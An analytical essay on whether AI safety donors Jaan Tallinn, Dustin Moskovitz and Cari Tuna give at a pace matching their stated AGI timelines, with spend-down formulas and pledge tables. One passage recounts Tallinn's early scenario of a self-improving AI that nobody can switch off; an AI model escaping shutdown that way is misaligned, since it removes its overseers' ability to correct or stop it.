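# How AI safety megadonors' giving pace compares with their stated AGI timelines

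## Timelines, giving horizons and how to measure a donor's pace

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. A few very rich people pay for much of it. Some of them say publicly that AI is advancing dangerously fast, and some have also promised to give away most or all of their fortunes. Published figures can partly show whether these donors are giving at a pace that fits when they expect advanced AI to arrive.

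Suppose a donor has $10 billion, thinks that AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work will probably exist within five years, and gives away $600 million a year. If the donor's investments earn 5% a year, they bring in about $500 million in the first year, so the gifts shrink the fortune by only about $100 million. If the donor kept giving $600 million a year, the money would last about 36 years, and 94% of it would remain after five years.

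There are few real donors. Hsu's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* introduces Jaan Tallinn as a founding engineer of Skype who invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana. Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter who is married to Moskovitz, chairs Good Ventures, the foundation the couple started in 2011. Good Ventures has no staff, and most of its grants follow the recommendations of Coefficient Giving, a funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Several other donors made their money in AI companies or cryptocurrency.

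### What a timeline contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, one of the competing definitions listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

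The wording of the question can move a forecast by decades. An October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers used two wordings. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of AI that can do any human "task" by 2047, and of AI that can do any "occupation" by 2116. As *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …* points out, AI that can do any task would seem able to do any occupation, so the 69-year gap probably comes from how people read the question.

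A timeline is a person's view of when AGI will arrive. In full, it is a set of probabilities over dates, but in conversation people reduce it to one number in different ways. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* distinguishes the median (the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived) from the average date across only those futures in which AGI arrives. The average across all futures is undefined for anyone who thinks AGI might never arrive. Some people mean the mode, the most likely year, which tends to be earlier than the median because these forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

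A median alone can be a poor summary of a forecast. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI soon. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and the median was 2030, four years away. But the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

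Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November forecast he co-wrote, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Even these forecasters put at least a third of the probability on later dates.

Other informed people expect AGI much later. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median moves to the later 2050s, by rough interpolation.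 These long medians deserve some discount because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected slower progress than occurred.

Each point on the distribution implies a different deadline for a donor. In February 2024, Kokotajlo used the median, expecting "to need the money sometime in the next 3 years" because he put the chance of AGI by about then at 50%. The remark appears in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. *AI Risk timelines*, an essay from January 2026, argues for using the date by which the chance reaches 10%, because nobody should plan to be ready for a catastrophe only half the time. The late tail matters too, because a donor who spends everything by 2030 has nothing left to give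 if AGI arrives in 2045.

### Promises with a date and promises without one

A giving horizon is the date or life event by which a donor intends to have given the money away. Spending down means giving away all the capital instead of keeping a permanent endowment. In *The Work of a Lifetime*, a guide from the investment firm Cambridge Associates, O'Donnell and Chen put yearly spending from a perpetual endowment at 4–5% and say that a spend-down fund can give 10% or more. They add that some spend-down funds have a fixed closing date, while others run for somebody's lifetime.

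If a donor sets a closing date, outsiders can calculate how fast the donor needs to give. In the Gates Foundation's *Our story*, Bill Gates commits to giving away about $200 billion and closing the foundation at the end of 2045. That averages about $10 billion a year, and by 2030 it should be fairly clear whether the foundation is on schedule.

Moskovitz and Tuna have set no date for finishing their giving. In *Our Story*, they promise to carry on "until we've moved the last dollar out the door", and Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, says they aim to spend down in their lifetimes. Both were about forty in 2025. They could keep that promise by giving evenly for forty years, or by giving very little until their seventies and then a great deal, so it barely limits how much they give in any particular year. The Giving Pledge, which they signed in 2010, is looser still,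 since signers commit to giving at least half of their fortune and can do so in their wills. In 2025, a reader asked Tallinn about a plan for the end game in light of his timelines. Tallinn replied, in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, that there was "no plan" because the timelines were too uncertain.

Even a sincere decision to spend down may barely change how fast a foundation gives. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Perpetuity or Spend-Down* describes a study of foundations that had decided to close. Some had no closing date, and a third of the foundations felt that the decision had no influence on them.

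The payout rate measures a donor's actual pace of giving. It is a year's giving divided by the donor's wealth at the start of that year. The U.S. Code sets a minimum payout for private foundations, which must distribute each year roughly 5% of the assets they do not use directly for their charitable work. This minimum does not apply to wealth that a donor still holds personally.

Researchers have used similar yardsticks for AI safety. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) advised funders to spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the field was spending at most 3% at the time. In 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked when Good Ventures would first give away 5% of Moskovitz's wealth in one year.

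A donor's payout rate means little unless it is compared with the return on the donor's investments. A fortune that earns 5% a year and gives away 5% stays the same size. Inside Philanthropy's *What Do the Terms “Perpetuity” and “Spend Down” Mean?* puts the average return closer to 10%, which is why foundations that pay out the legal minimum can last forever.

### How long a fortune lasts

The implied horizon does that. It is the number of years the wealth would last at the present level of giving and an assumed return. Let W be the wealth today, g the sum the donor gives each year, and r the yearly return. If w(t) is the wealth after t years, the return adds r·w and the gifts take away g:

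dw/dt = r·w − g

At one level of wealth, g/r, the two cancel out. A fortune smaller than that shrinks, and it shrinks faster as time goes on, because money that has gone no longer earns anything. The gap between the fortune and g/r grows by a factor of e^(rt), which gives

w(t) = g/r − (g/r − W)·e^(rt)

The money runs out at the time T when w(T) = 0. Solving for T, with ln for the natural logarithm:

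T = (1/r) · ln( g / (g − rW) )

If g is no larger than rW, the return covers the gifts and the money never runs out.

For the invented donor, W is $10 billion and r is 5%, so rW is $0.5 billion. Giving $1 billion a year exhausts the fortune in 20 × ln 2, or about 14 years. Giving $0.6 billion a year exhausts it in 20 × ln 6, or about 36 years. Cutting gifts by 40% makes the money last more than two and a half times as long because only gifts in excess of the return reduce the capital, and that excess falls from $500 million to $100 million.

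The formula also matches professional practice. O'Donnell and Chen model a $100 million fund that pays out $11.1 million a year and closes after 15 years, with a mix of investments that changes as the closing date approaches. The formula gives the same annual payout if the return is constant at about 7.5%.

If the donor expects AGI in year t, the more telling figure is the share of the fortune still unspent at that point, w(t)/W. For the same $10 billion at 5%:

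| Years from now | Left at $0.6bn a year | Left at $1bn a year | Left at $2.26bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 89% | 63% |
| 5 | 94% | 72% | 0% |
| 10 | 87% | 35% | 0% |
| 20 | 66% | 0% | 0% |

The last column solves the formula for g, the amount a donor must give each year to use up the money in exactly T years. This spend-down rate is g = rW / (1 − e^(−rT)). It is $2.26 billion a year for five years, or 23% of the starting wealth, and $0.58 billion a year for forty. A donor who gives $0.6 billion a year is therefore on pace to keep a promise to give everything away in a lifetime, but is giving at about a quarter of the rate a five-year deadline would require.

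A donor's pace can also be measured against a probability distribution instead of a single date. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 10% chance of expert-level AI within about a year, a 50% chance within four years, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Giving $0.6 billion a year, the hypothetical donor would have 99% of the money left after about a year, 96% after four years and half after 25.

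The implied horizon depends heavily on r. With a return of 3%, gifts of $0.6 billion would empty the fortune in 23 years; with 7% they never would. If the donor plans to raise the gifts with inflation, r should be the return after inflation. These fortunes also don't grow smoothly. Tallinn tied a pledge to the price of the cryptocurrency ether, whose lowest price of the year nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024. An implied horizon reflects the present pace of giving, and a jump in the price of one asset can change it overnight.

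The formula also assumes that the donor gives a fixed sum every year. A donor who gave the same $0.6 billion in the first year, but then gave 6% of the remaining fortune each year, would still have about 70% of the original fortune after 36 years.

### Which money counts

Most large donors to AI safety also give to other causes. Berger lists malaria, clean water, farm animal welfare and housing policy among those that Good Ventures money supports. The implied horizon has to use total giving, because money given to any cause reduces the fortune. If only $100 million of the invented donor's $600 million went to AI safety, using that smaller figure in the formula would wrongly imply that the fortune will last forever.

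Giving for AI safety is a separate measure of how fast money reaches the cause to which a short timeline is most directly relevant. In the invented case, it is 1% of wealth a year. Two careful people could get different totals from the same grants, because it isn't always clear which ones count as AI safety. Berger describes separate programmes for technical AI safety and AI governance, but also one that trains and connects people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks in general, and a forecasting programme that funds some AI work.

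The other distinction is between pledged money and paid money. A donor may publicly promise money, transfer it to their own foundation, award a grant and pay it, sometimes to another grantmaker, before anyone hires a researcher with it. Coacci (2025) reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that Moskovitz and Tuna have about $10 billion of their own and another $10 billion already in the foundation. Both amounts belong in W because neither has reached a charity yet. Counting both the transfer into the foundation and the foundation's later grants as giving would count the same money twice.

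Official figures are not enough to determine a donor's pace. Under IRS rules, a foundation's yearly distributions can include reasonable administrative costs and, under certain conditions, money that it has only set aside for a project. These distributions generally exclude gifts to organisations that the foundation or its insiders control.

Tallinn's own accounts are better suited to measuring pace. They count "endpoint grants", meaning money that has reached an organisation that will use it rather than an intermediary. Even there, the distinction is hard to apply. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* notes that the year's $22 million included $1.9 million for groups that pass money on, and that some of that money probably did not belong in the total. The yearly figures are also imprecise about timing, because some of Tallinn's 2024 grants were still going out in early 2025.

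## What Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna have said about when AGI will come

Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna have all said much less in public about when AGI will arrive than about how dangerous AI is and how fast it is moving.

A few of Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna's statements give a date or a probability for AGI, and only these count as timelines. The others give a probability of catastrophe, call on companies and governments to slow down, or express urgency without a date.

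Someone's estimate of the risk from AI doesn't tell us when they expect AGI. Two people could both think AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, while one is sure that AGI will exist by 2030 and the other expects it around 2090. The first would expect to have about four years left to spend money on the problem, and the second more than sixty. It is just as hard to infer a date from a call to slow down, since someone might want a slowdown because they think AGI is two years away or because they think the safety work will take thirty years. Calling the problem urgent is even vaguer, because a problem that takes decades to solve is urgent decades ahead.

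These are the three donors' main statements, in date order. A warning without a date or number counts as a statement of urgency.

| Date | Who | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Tallinn | AI safety is making progress against an unknown deadline | Urgency with no date |
| November 2020 | Tallinn | Superhuman AI could destroy humanity | Urgency with no date |
| 2023 | Tallinn, through the Future of Life Institute | Developers should pause frontier AI for six months | Call to slow down |
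| February 2023 | Moskovitz | AGI now looks closer than it did about five years ago | Urgency with no date |
| August 2023 | Moskovitz | Extremely powerful AI could come next year, or in ten years | Urgency; the dates are only scenarios |
| 2025 | Tallinn, through the Future of Life Institute | Nobody should rush to superintelligence without broad agreement | Call to slow down |
| October 2025 | Moskovitz | "Pretty much a short timelines person" | Urgency with no date |
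| April 2026 | Tallinn | "Probably years, not decades" | Timeline, though a vague one |
| April 2026 | Tallinn | About 80% "doomed" if Tallinn stopped working on AI risk | Probability of catastrophe |
| 2026 | Tuna | The urgency "became very real" | Urgency with no date |
| November 2026 | Moskovitz | AI is "moving too fast" and developers should slow down | Call to slow down |

### Tallinn: from an unknown deadline to "years, not decades"

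Tallinn came to the subject through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was among the first to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. In 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype, Tallinn found Yudkowsky's essays and wrote software to make them easier to read. The two met in 2009. Tallinn told this story on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, and also recalled a 2013 talk called "Why Now?", about the odd coincidence of being alive at what might be the most consequential time in the history of the universe. Tallinn was referring to the 21st century as a whole, which then had 87 years left.

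By 2018 Tallinn had become less sure of how AI would develop. In a fireside chat in San Francisco that year, he said he had started with one crisp scenario, in which an AI system in a laboratory begins improving itself and suddenly nobody can switch it off. Since then other people had put forward different scenarios. In one, AI becomes about as capable as humans without understanding its own workings, so there is no sudden takeoff, but humans are no longer the best planners on the planet. Tallinn looked for a bug in each argument, as a programmer would, and gave the argument some probability if he couldn't find one. He didn't specify the probabilities or give any years. He thought the field was making great progress, but against an unknown deadline.

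In the same conversation, he connected AI to his own budget. Half-jokingly, he put a very significant probability on the human economy not surviving the arrival of human-level AI. He said it would then make no sense to be at his richest just as money became meaningless, so he needed to look at how much time he had left to spend it, and to give more. This is the clearest case of any of the three donors reasoning from AI's arrival to a pace of giving, although the reasoning depends on when human-level AI arrives, and he didn't give a date.

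Two years later, Tallinn was still warning about the danger without saying when it would come. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reported on Tallinn's gift to Faculty, a London AI company, for work on problems in existing systems such as bias and lack of transparency. Tallinn explained that methods for understanding today's AI might also make it safer to deploy something smarter than people.

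Since 2023 Tallinn has argued publicly for slowing AI down. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, has taken part in several open letters and initiated two of them. In the 2023 letter, it called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. Tallinn said on Manifold that the institute chose a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without governments. He did not present six months as an estimate of how much time was left or how long the safety work would take. In the 2025 letter, the institute asked for wide agreement from scientists and the public before anyone rushed to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As Tallinn described them, neither demand came with a forecast.

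Tallinn made a similar case in interviews. The Trajectory's *Jaan Tallinn* is subtitled "The Case for a Pause Before We Birth AGI", and Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* (2024) returns to the call for a moratorium. By 2026 his slogan was "no self-sustaining AI, please", by which he meant no AI that can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. He estimated that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on safety. He didn't think a company could fix this by slowing down alone, because it would drop out of the race and the others would carry on. Lobbying the current US administration had achieved little, so he was shifting towards building public demand for rules. Someone who expected AGI within months would probably not choose this strategy, because it is slow.

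Of the three donors, only Tallinn has given a real timeline, in that 2026 interview, which he recorded in late April and Hsu released on 21 May. Asked about timelines, Tallinn called them "highly uncertain" and said the weakest thing he could say was that they were "probably years, not decades". He added that he had double-digit uncertainty, meaning that he was not 90% sure of any of these claims.

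Taken literally, his remark puts the chance that AGI takes decades or never comes between 10% and 50%, since "probably" implies more than 50% and he was less than 90% sure. If "not decades" means less than twenty years, he thinks AGI will probably arrive before 2046. If it means less than ten, the date is 2036. These estimates are rough because the remark was offhand, and since he called it the weakest thing he could say, he may well expect AGI sooner than either date.

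He also didn't say which event his timeline was for. The interviewer asked only about "timelines", and much of the conversation was about self-sustaining AI, which could arrive some years after AGI because it would need robots, factories and power plants as well as intellectual ability.

Tallinn then said that he mostly deferred to *AI 2027*, a report he had supported, or to other people who think about timelines. Rodriguez describes *AI 2027* as a detailed scenario that leads from today's AI systems to superintelligence by the end of the decade. She gives the median estimate of its author, Daniel Kokotajlo, as 2029. Attributing that date to Tallinn as well would be a mistake.

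A scenario follows a single path, and people who find it plausible can still disagree about how likely it is. Tallinn also said "mostly", and the other people he might defer to don't all agree with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's forecast has changed since the interview, and Tallinn's may not have changed with it. The deference does show that Tallinn takes very early dates seriously. When the interviewer remarked that the report had been pretty accurate so far, and that this was not a comfortable thought, Tallinn agreed.

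Someone in the audience asked Tallinn whether the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, could be an existential risk (a threat of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster) without further breakthroughs. He said that transformers might not be enough, but he would bet that they were. His answer also hints at how soon he expects AGI, because many people with long timelines think AGI still needs some undiscovered idea, and he apparently doesn't.

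The most precise number in the interview is a probability of catastrophe. Tallinn avoids giving an explicit figure, partly because he worries about self-fulfilling prophecies and partly because he doesn't want to undermine his own efforts to lower it. But in a hypothetical world where he gave up on AI risk and spent his time dancing, he said, "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something".

Outsiders can't work out his actual estimate from this without knowing how much he thinks his work helps. His estimate is 79% if he thinks his work lowers the risk by one percentage point, and 40% if he thinks it halves the risk. Neither figure has a date attached, so both are equally consistent with AGI in 2028 and AGI in 2060, and neither can be used to calculate how fast he should be giving.

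Tallinn also said that these beliefs affect him little from day to day. He said he consciously considers the situation horrible, but the intuitive part of his mind is "clueless" about it, so he sleeps well. Some friends have argued that he should train his intuitions to be more alarmed, because it would make him more effective. He thought they were probably right, but preferred not to. This matters when comparing his words with his giving, because a person can sincerely hold a belief about AGI without feeling the pressure that would normally come with it. His 2025 remark about having no end-game plan is consistent with this.

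### Moskovitz: shorter timelines, but no date

Moskovitz was sceptical at first. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded on 10 October 2025, he recalled investing in the AI company Vicarious from 2012 and dismissing the dangers as science fiction. He had assumed that developers would keep powerful AI off the internet and turn it off if something went wrong. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, he still thought that such models couldn't do maths and would never scale. He had stated these doubts as testable assumptions, which later proved wrong.

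By February 2023 Moskovitz was talking about timelines directly. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced a break from running the organisation with Alexander Berger to explore working on AI safety himself. When a reader asked in the comments whether the foundation's spending on long-term risks might now fall, Moskovitz replied that he expected it to rise. He thought they were underfunding work on existential risk, partly because another large funder, linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had disappeared, and partly because "I've updated towards shorter AI timelines in the past ~5 years".

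He offered this statement about timelines as a reason to spend more, so it bears closely on his pace of giving. But it gives only the direction of the change. Someone who moved from 2070 to 2050 and someone who moved from 2035 to 2028 would both have updated towards shorter timelines, yet they should have very different budgets.

Karnofsky wrote in the post above the comment that transformative AI could possibly arrive within the decade, though he put the chance at no more than 50%. There is good reason not to attribute this estimate to Moskovitz. Moskovitz told Stratechery that while he was running Asana, he would get drawn into conversations in which he disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but didn't have time to pursue his side of the argument. He didn't say what the disagreements were about, but they suggest that his advisers' views are a poor substitute for his own.

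Moskovitz has given probabilities on other questions. In another comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without an early grant from Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". He also hoped the grant had slowed AI down and was sceptical that it had sped AI up. He offered no comparable figure for AGI.

Moskovitz came closest to naming a date in August 2023. In *Dustin Moskovitz, Co-Founder of Asana and Facebook*, Ferriss asked him what the risks from AI were and how he assigned probabilities to them. Moskovitz described the risks at length but gave no percentages. He disagreed with the physicist David Deutsch, who wants no constraints on AI, mainly about speed. Moskovitz thought ordinary trial and error could solve the safety problems, but that people usually have decades to solve very hard problems. He said extremely powerful systems could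 arrive "maybe next year" in a fast takeoff, or "maybe 10 years from now" with more moderate progress, and he did not think even ten years was obviously enough time.

He used the years in that answer to make a point about preparation. He named a fast case, 2024, and a slower one, 2033, without saying how likely he thought either was, and he didn't rule out a later date. There is therefore little support for treating either year as his forecast.

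He was a little more specific about biological weapons. He said language models at the time gave only slight help to someone trying to build one, but the worry was that they would become really useful within one to three more generations. This is a loose forecast of a dangerous ability that could come well before AGI. He called the overall risks very serious but thought them less likely to materialise than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic people in the field, so this leaves a wide range for his own estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

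Moskovitz used his strongest language about timing two years later, in the Stratechery interview. He had stepped down as Asana's chief executive earlier in 2025. He gave personal reasons, including exhaustion and a dislike of managing people, but he also wanted to concentrate on pandemics and AI safety. "I'm pretty much a short timelines person, so I think these problems are now", he said.

Later in the conversation he was more cautious, saying that his timelines were "inclusive of short timelines", which made it worth acting, but that he did not know what was going to happen. This is a weaker claim than being a "short timelines person", which would normally mean thinking AGI will probably come soon. Timelines that include short ones need only give early dates a meaningful chance. A donor with a 15% chance of AGI by 2030 and a median of 2045 could sincerely describe their timelines this way.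 So could a donor with a median of 2028, who would have reason to spend much faster.

He did expect AI to become much more capable. He thought that making models bigger would not be enough to produce artificial superintelligence, because the software built around a model matters a great deal, but that developers were on the right path and "we will get there". When the interviewer asked whether a single AI would win out, he predicted that there would be several "if we survive". He thereby conceded a real chance of catastrophe but did not say how large it was. His dated forecasts were about office work. For example, he thought that within two years people would no longer format slides themselves.

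In 2025, Moskovitz kept some distance from the people calling for a pause. He described them as a particular subgroup of effective altruists and said, "I'm not on that letter". He did want the industry to move more slowly. Otherwise, he expected something "pretty bad" to happen, followed by a backlash that would hurt AI companies and Asana.

Thirteen months later, on 19 November 2026, the *New York Times* quoted a statement from Moskovitz saying that AI was "moving too fast" and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should "slow down and stop racing" (article reposted in part in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The *Times* also reported multiple social media posts in which he worried that Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too quickly for society to control. Anthropic was going public that day, in an offering that would have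 earned Moskovitz and Tuna billions had they not already moved their stake into a nonprofit.

This was blunter than anything he had told Stratechery, and he was aiming it at a company whose board meetings he used to attend as an observer. But it is a call to slow down, not a forecast of when AGI will come. "Too fast" means faster than society can cope with, so someone could believe it whether they expected AGI in 2027 or in 2045. He may have shortened his timelines since 2025, or he may have become more worried about how the companies were behaving.

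Moskovitz does not give a year by which he expects AGI, or a probability that it will arrive by a particular date, in any of these interviews, comments and statements. They show at most that his timelines shortened between about 2018 and 2023, and that by 2025 he took early dates seriously enough to rearrange his working life.

### Tuna: a distant problem becomes urgent

Tuna has worked on the couple's philanthropy for about 15 years, but she has said she came round to AI slowly. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society, she was asked what she had changed her mind about. She said that for most of her career her heart had been in global health and development, which felt tangible. She was glad that colleagues were working on AI safety but did not fully share their sense of urgency.

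Tuna and Moskovitz began funding AI safety work in 2015. The field was small then, most people found the risks speculative, and the time when any of it would matter "seemed distant". As AI progressed faster each year, Tuna said, "the urgency became very real to me, too".

Tuna gave no dates in that account. By "distant" she could have meant twenty years or sixty, and she was talking about when the risks would start to matter, which may not coincide with AGI's arrival. She also didn't say how far away AGI looks to her now, so the interview, like Moskovitz's forum comment, shows only the direction in which her view has moved.

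Tuna said that no single argument persuaded her. She watched the evidence of progress build up and trusted the colleagues who were closest to it. That trust is some evidence that she takes their timelines seriously, as Tallinn does with *AI 2027*, but it doesn't show that she shares their estimates. She also said that she feels no less urgency about global health than before, particularly as major institutions have pulled back from it. A donor who finds several causes urgent may have good reason not to put everything into the one with the nearest deadline.

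In his statement to the *Times*, Moskovitz said that "Cari and I" had invested in Anthropic to promote safety and not racing. His later sentences about AI moving too fast did not mention Tuna, so they can be attributed only to him, though she may well agree with them.

The Stanford interview ended with a question about what success would look like in five to ten years. Tuna hoped that by then their giving would have helped the world navigate transformative AI in a way that is good for people, and that malaria and tuberculosis would be close to elimination. The interviewer chose the period and Tuna was describing hopes, so her answer may not mean that she expects AI to transform the world within ten years.

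## Jaan Tallinn's pledge and yearly giving

Tallinn has been vague about when AGI will arrive, but he made a specific commitment about how much he would give from 2020 to 2024. He announced it in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, a short post from 2020. Every spring from 2021 to 2025, he reported how much he had owed for the previous year and how much he had given.

### How the pledge worked

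Tallinn pledged to make endpoint grants each calendar year worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest dollar price of the cryptocurrency ether.

Tallinn's pledged minimum for 2022 was about $19.9 million, or 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year ($993.64). He gave about $23 million, according to his 2022 overview, roughly $3 million more than the minimum. In 2024, ether's lowest price was $2,100, so his minimum was $42 million, and he gave $51 million.

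Because the pledge used ether's lowest price of the year, Tallinn could set aside 20,000 ether in January, sell it on any day that year, and raise at least the amount he owed. He would usually need to sell less. In 2024, for example, selling 14,000 ether at $3,000 each would have covered the $42 million. A new low during the year reduced the amount he owed, and a later rally did not raise it again. If ether had crashed to $500 in December 2024, he would have owed $10 million for the year instead of $42 million.

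Tallinn doesn't explain in his yearly posts why he chose ether, but he was already giving it away. *Fortune* (2020) found in company filings that he gave Faculty, the London AI company, 350 ether in January 2018 and 50 bitcoin in March 2020. The ether was worth about $434,000 at the time, or $1,240 per ether, and the bitcoin about $316,000. A donor whose wealth is partly in ether might reasonably want his pledge to rise and fall with its price.

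Only the price of ether could change the pledge from one year to the next. Tallinn would have owed $19.9 million for 2022 whether he had become convinced that year that AGI would arrive in 2025 or that it was fifty years away. He promised 20,000 ether every year, whereas a pledge designed around an early AGI date could have put more of the money first, say 40,000 ether in 2020 and less in each later year. The end date doesn't seem to have been an AGI forecast either, since he wrote when the pledge ended that "of course" his philanthropy would continue.

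Tallinn pledged to give the value of 100,000 ether over five years. That much ether was worth about $11 million at its lowest price in 2020, about $110 each, and $210 million at its lowest price in 2024. He owed a fifth of it each year at that year's price, so his total obligation came to about $102 million, mostly because ether rose in price after he made the pledge.

### What Tallinn gave each year

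| Year | Lowest ether price | Owed | Given | Given ÷ owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $110 | about $2.2M | $4.3M | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M | 1.53 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $23M | 1.16 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M | 1.85 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0M | $51M | 1.21 |
| Total | | about $102M | about $144M | 1.41 |

The price and the amount owed for 2020 are estimates calculated from *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, in which Tallinn wrote only that $4.3 million was about twice the minimum.

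Tallinn kept the pledge in all five years and gave about 40% more in total than he had promised. The doubtful items are too small to change that. Excluding all $1.9 million that went to regranting groups in 2021 would still leave $20.1 million, more than the $14.4 million he owed for that year. The $44 million for 2023 includes about $0.8 million for software development and administration, while the $51 million for 2024 excludes $2 million of similar costs. Without these costs in either year, his grants rose 18%, from $43.2 million to $51 million.

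In dollars, Tallinn's giving grew about twelvefold between 2020 and 2024. This was a very large increase for grantees, who pay salaries and rent in ordinary money. But ether's lowest price grew about nineteenfold over the same period. The last column of the table adjusts for the price and shows no upward trend. If Tallinn had been speeding up because AGI looked closer each year, he would probably have exceeded the minimum by a growing margin. Instead, the margin was largest in 2020 and 2023 and smallest in 2022.

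This is not conclusive, because Tallinn may have budgeted in dollars, and in dollars his giving did speed up a great deal. The margin above the minimum also depends on which day ether hit its low.

Tallinn's 2023 increase in giving is the one most likely to have been a response to AI progress, because his giving nearly doubled while ether's lowest price rose by only a fifth. The Future of Life Institute also called for a six-month pause that year. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, posted in May 2024, Tallinn told a reader that the top priority should be "to (quickly!) slow down the extinction race". He thought that if this succeeded, there would be time for more deliberate projects.

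Some of the $44 million reported for 2023 could be money Tallinn had committed well before that year. In his overview for 2021, he disclosed a substantial charitable project that he had left out of that year's total and might report retroactively in 2023 or 2024. He didn't mention the project again in his later posts. His giving also fell back to 1.21 times the minimum in 2024, which makes it hard to see 2023 as the start of a faster pace.

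Tallinn considered reporting that project later because, as he wrote in April 2022, if ether held its price he would owe more than the selection process of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could handle alone. SFF runs grant rounds that he pays for, and most of his 2020 grants had gone through it. This is a practical problem with the pledge because the price of ether can multiply in a few months, while finding and checking good recipients takes much longer. Ether's price fell sharply later in 2022, which reduced the amount he owed.

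Tallinn's yearly totals also cover more than AI safety. When a reader of the 2020 overview asked about his earlier support for the Longevity Research Institute, he replied that he had always thought extending human lives less important than reducing the risk of extinction, but that he was happy to fund both. He also spread his money widely in 2023. According to a list a reader posted under *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, the largest grants were $2.8 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation, about $1.8 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and $1.7 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Together these three made up only about a seventh of the year's total.

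### Giving since the pledge ended

Tallinn reported his 2024 results on 23 April 2025 and noted that they completed his five-year pledge. He had already made over $4 million in new endpoint grants in the first three months of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round. The round went ahead, and the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Tallinn as its funder.

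Both figures were minimums from early in the year, so their sum is a poor estimate of what Tallinn gave in 2025. Multiplying his first-quarter giving by four would be no better, because he gives much of his money through grant rounds that pay out later in the year.

Tallinn does not appear to have published an overview of his 2025 giving or made a new pledge. He posted each of the five earlier overviews between 23 April and 20 May, so one for 2025 would normally have appeared by the end of May 2026. He keeps the full list of grants on his website and may have updated it without announcing it. Even so, he seems to have stopped publishing overviews on his usual schedule while his fortune was growing very quickly.

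Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* reports that he has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through SFF. The $6 million difference between this newer total and the $144 million from the pledge years isn't a reliable measure of his giving since then, because his yearly totals include grants made outside SFF, and the $150 million may cover a different period or include other donors' money.

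### "No plan"

When a reader of the April 2025 post asked about an end-game plan, Tallinn replied that he had "no plan". He wrote that his timelines were uncertain, and that even if he knew for sure that money would stop mattering in two years, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on".

Tallinn's second reason would still apply if he were certain about the date. He gave the example of a two-year deadline and said that even then he would not know how to use the money. So news that AGI is close might not lead him to make a plan or give faster unless he also saw something worth funding.

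Tallinn's position seems to have changed since the 2018 fireside chat, when he concluded that he should give more because money might become meaningless. In 2025 he considered almost the same situation and didn't reach that conclusion. He had given away at least $144 million in between, so he may have learned how hard it is to find good uses for large sums.

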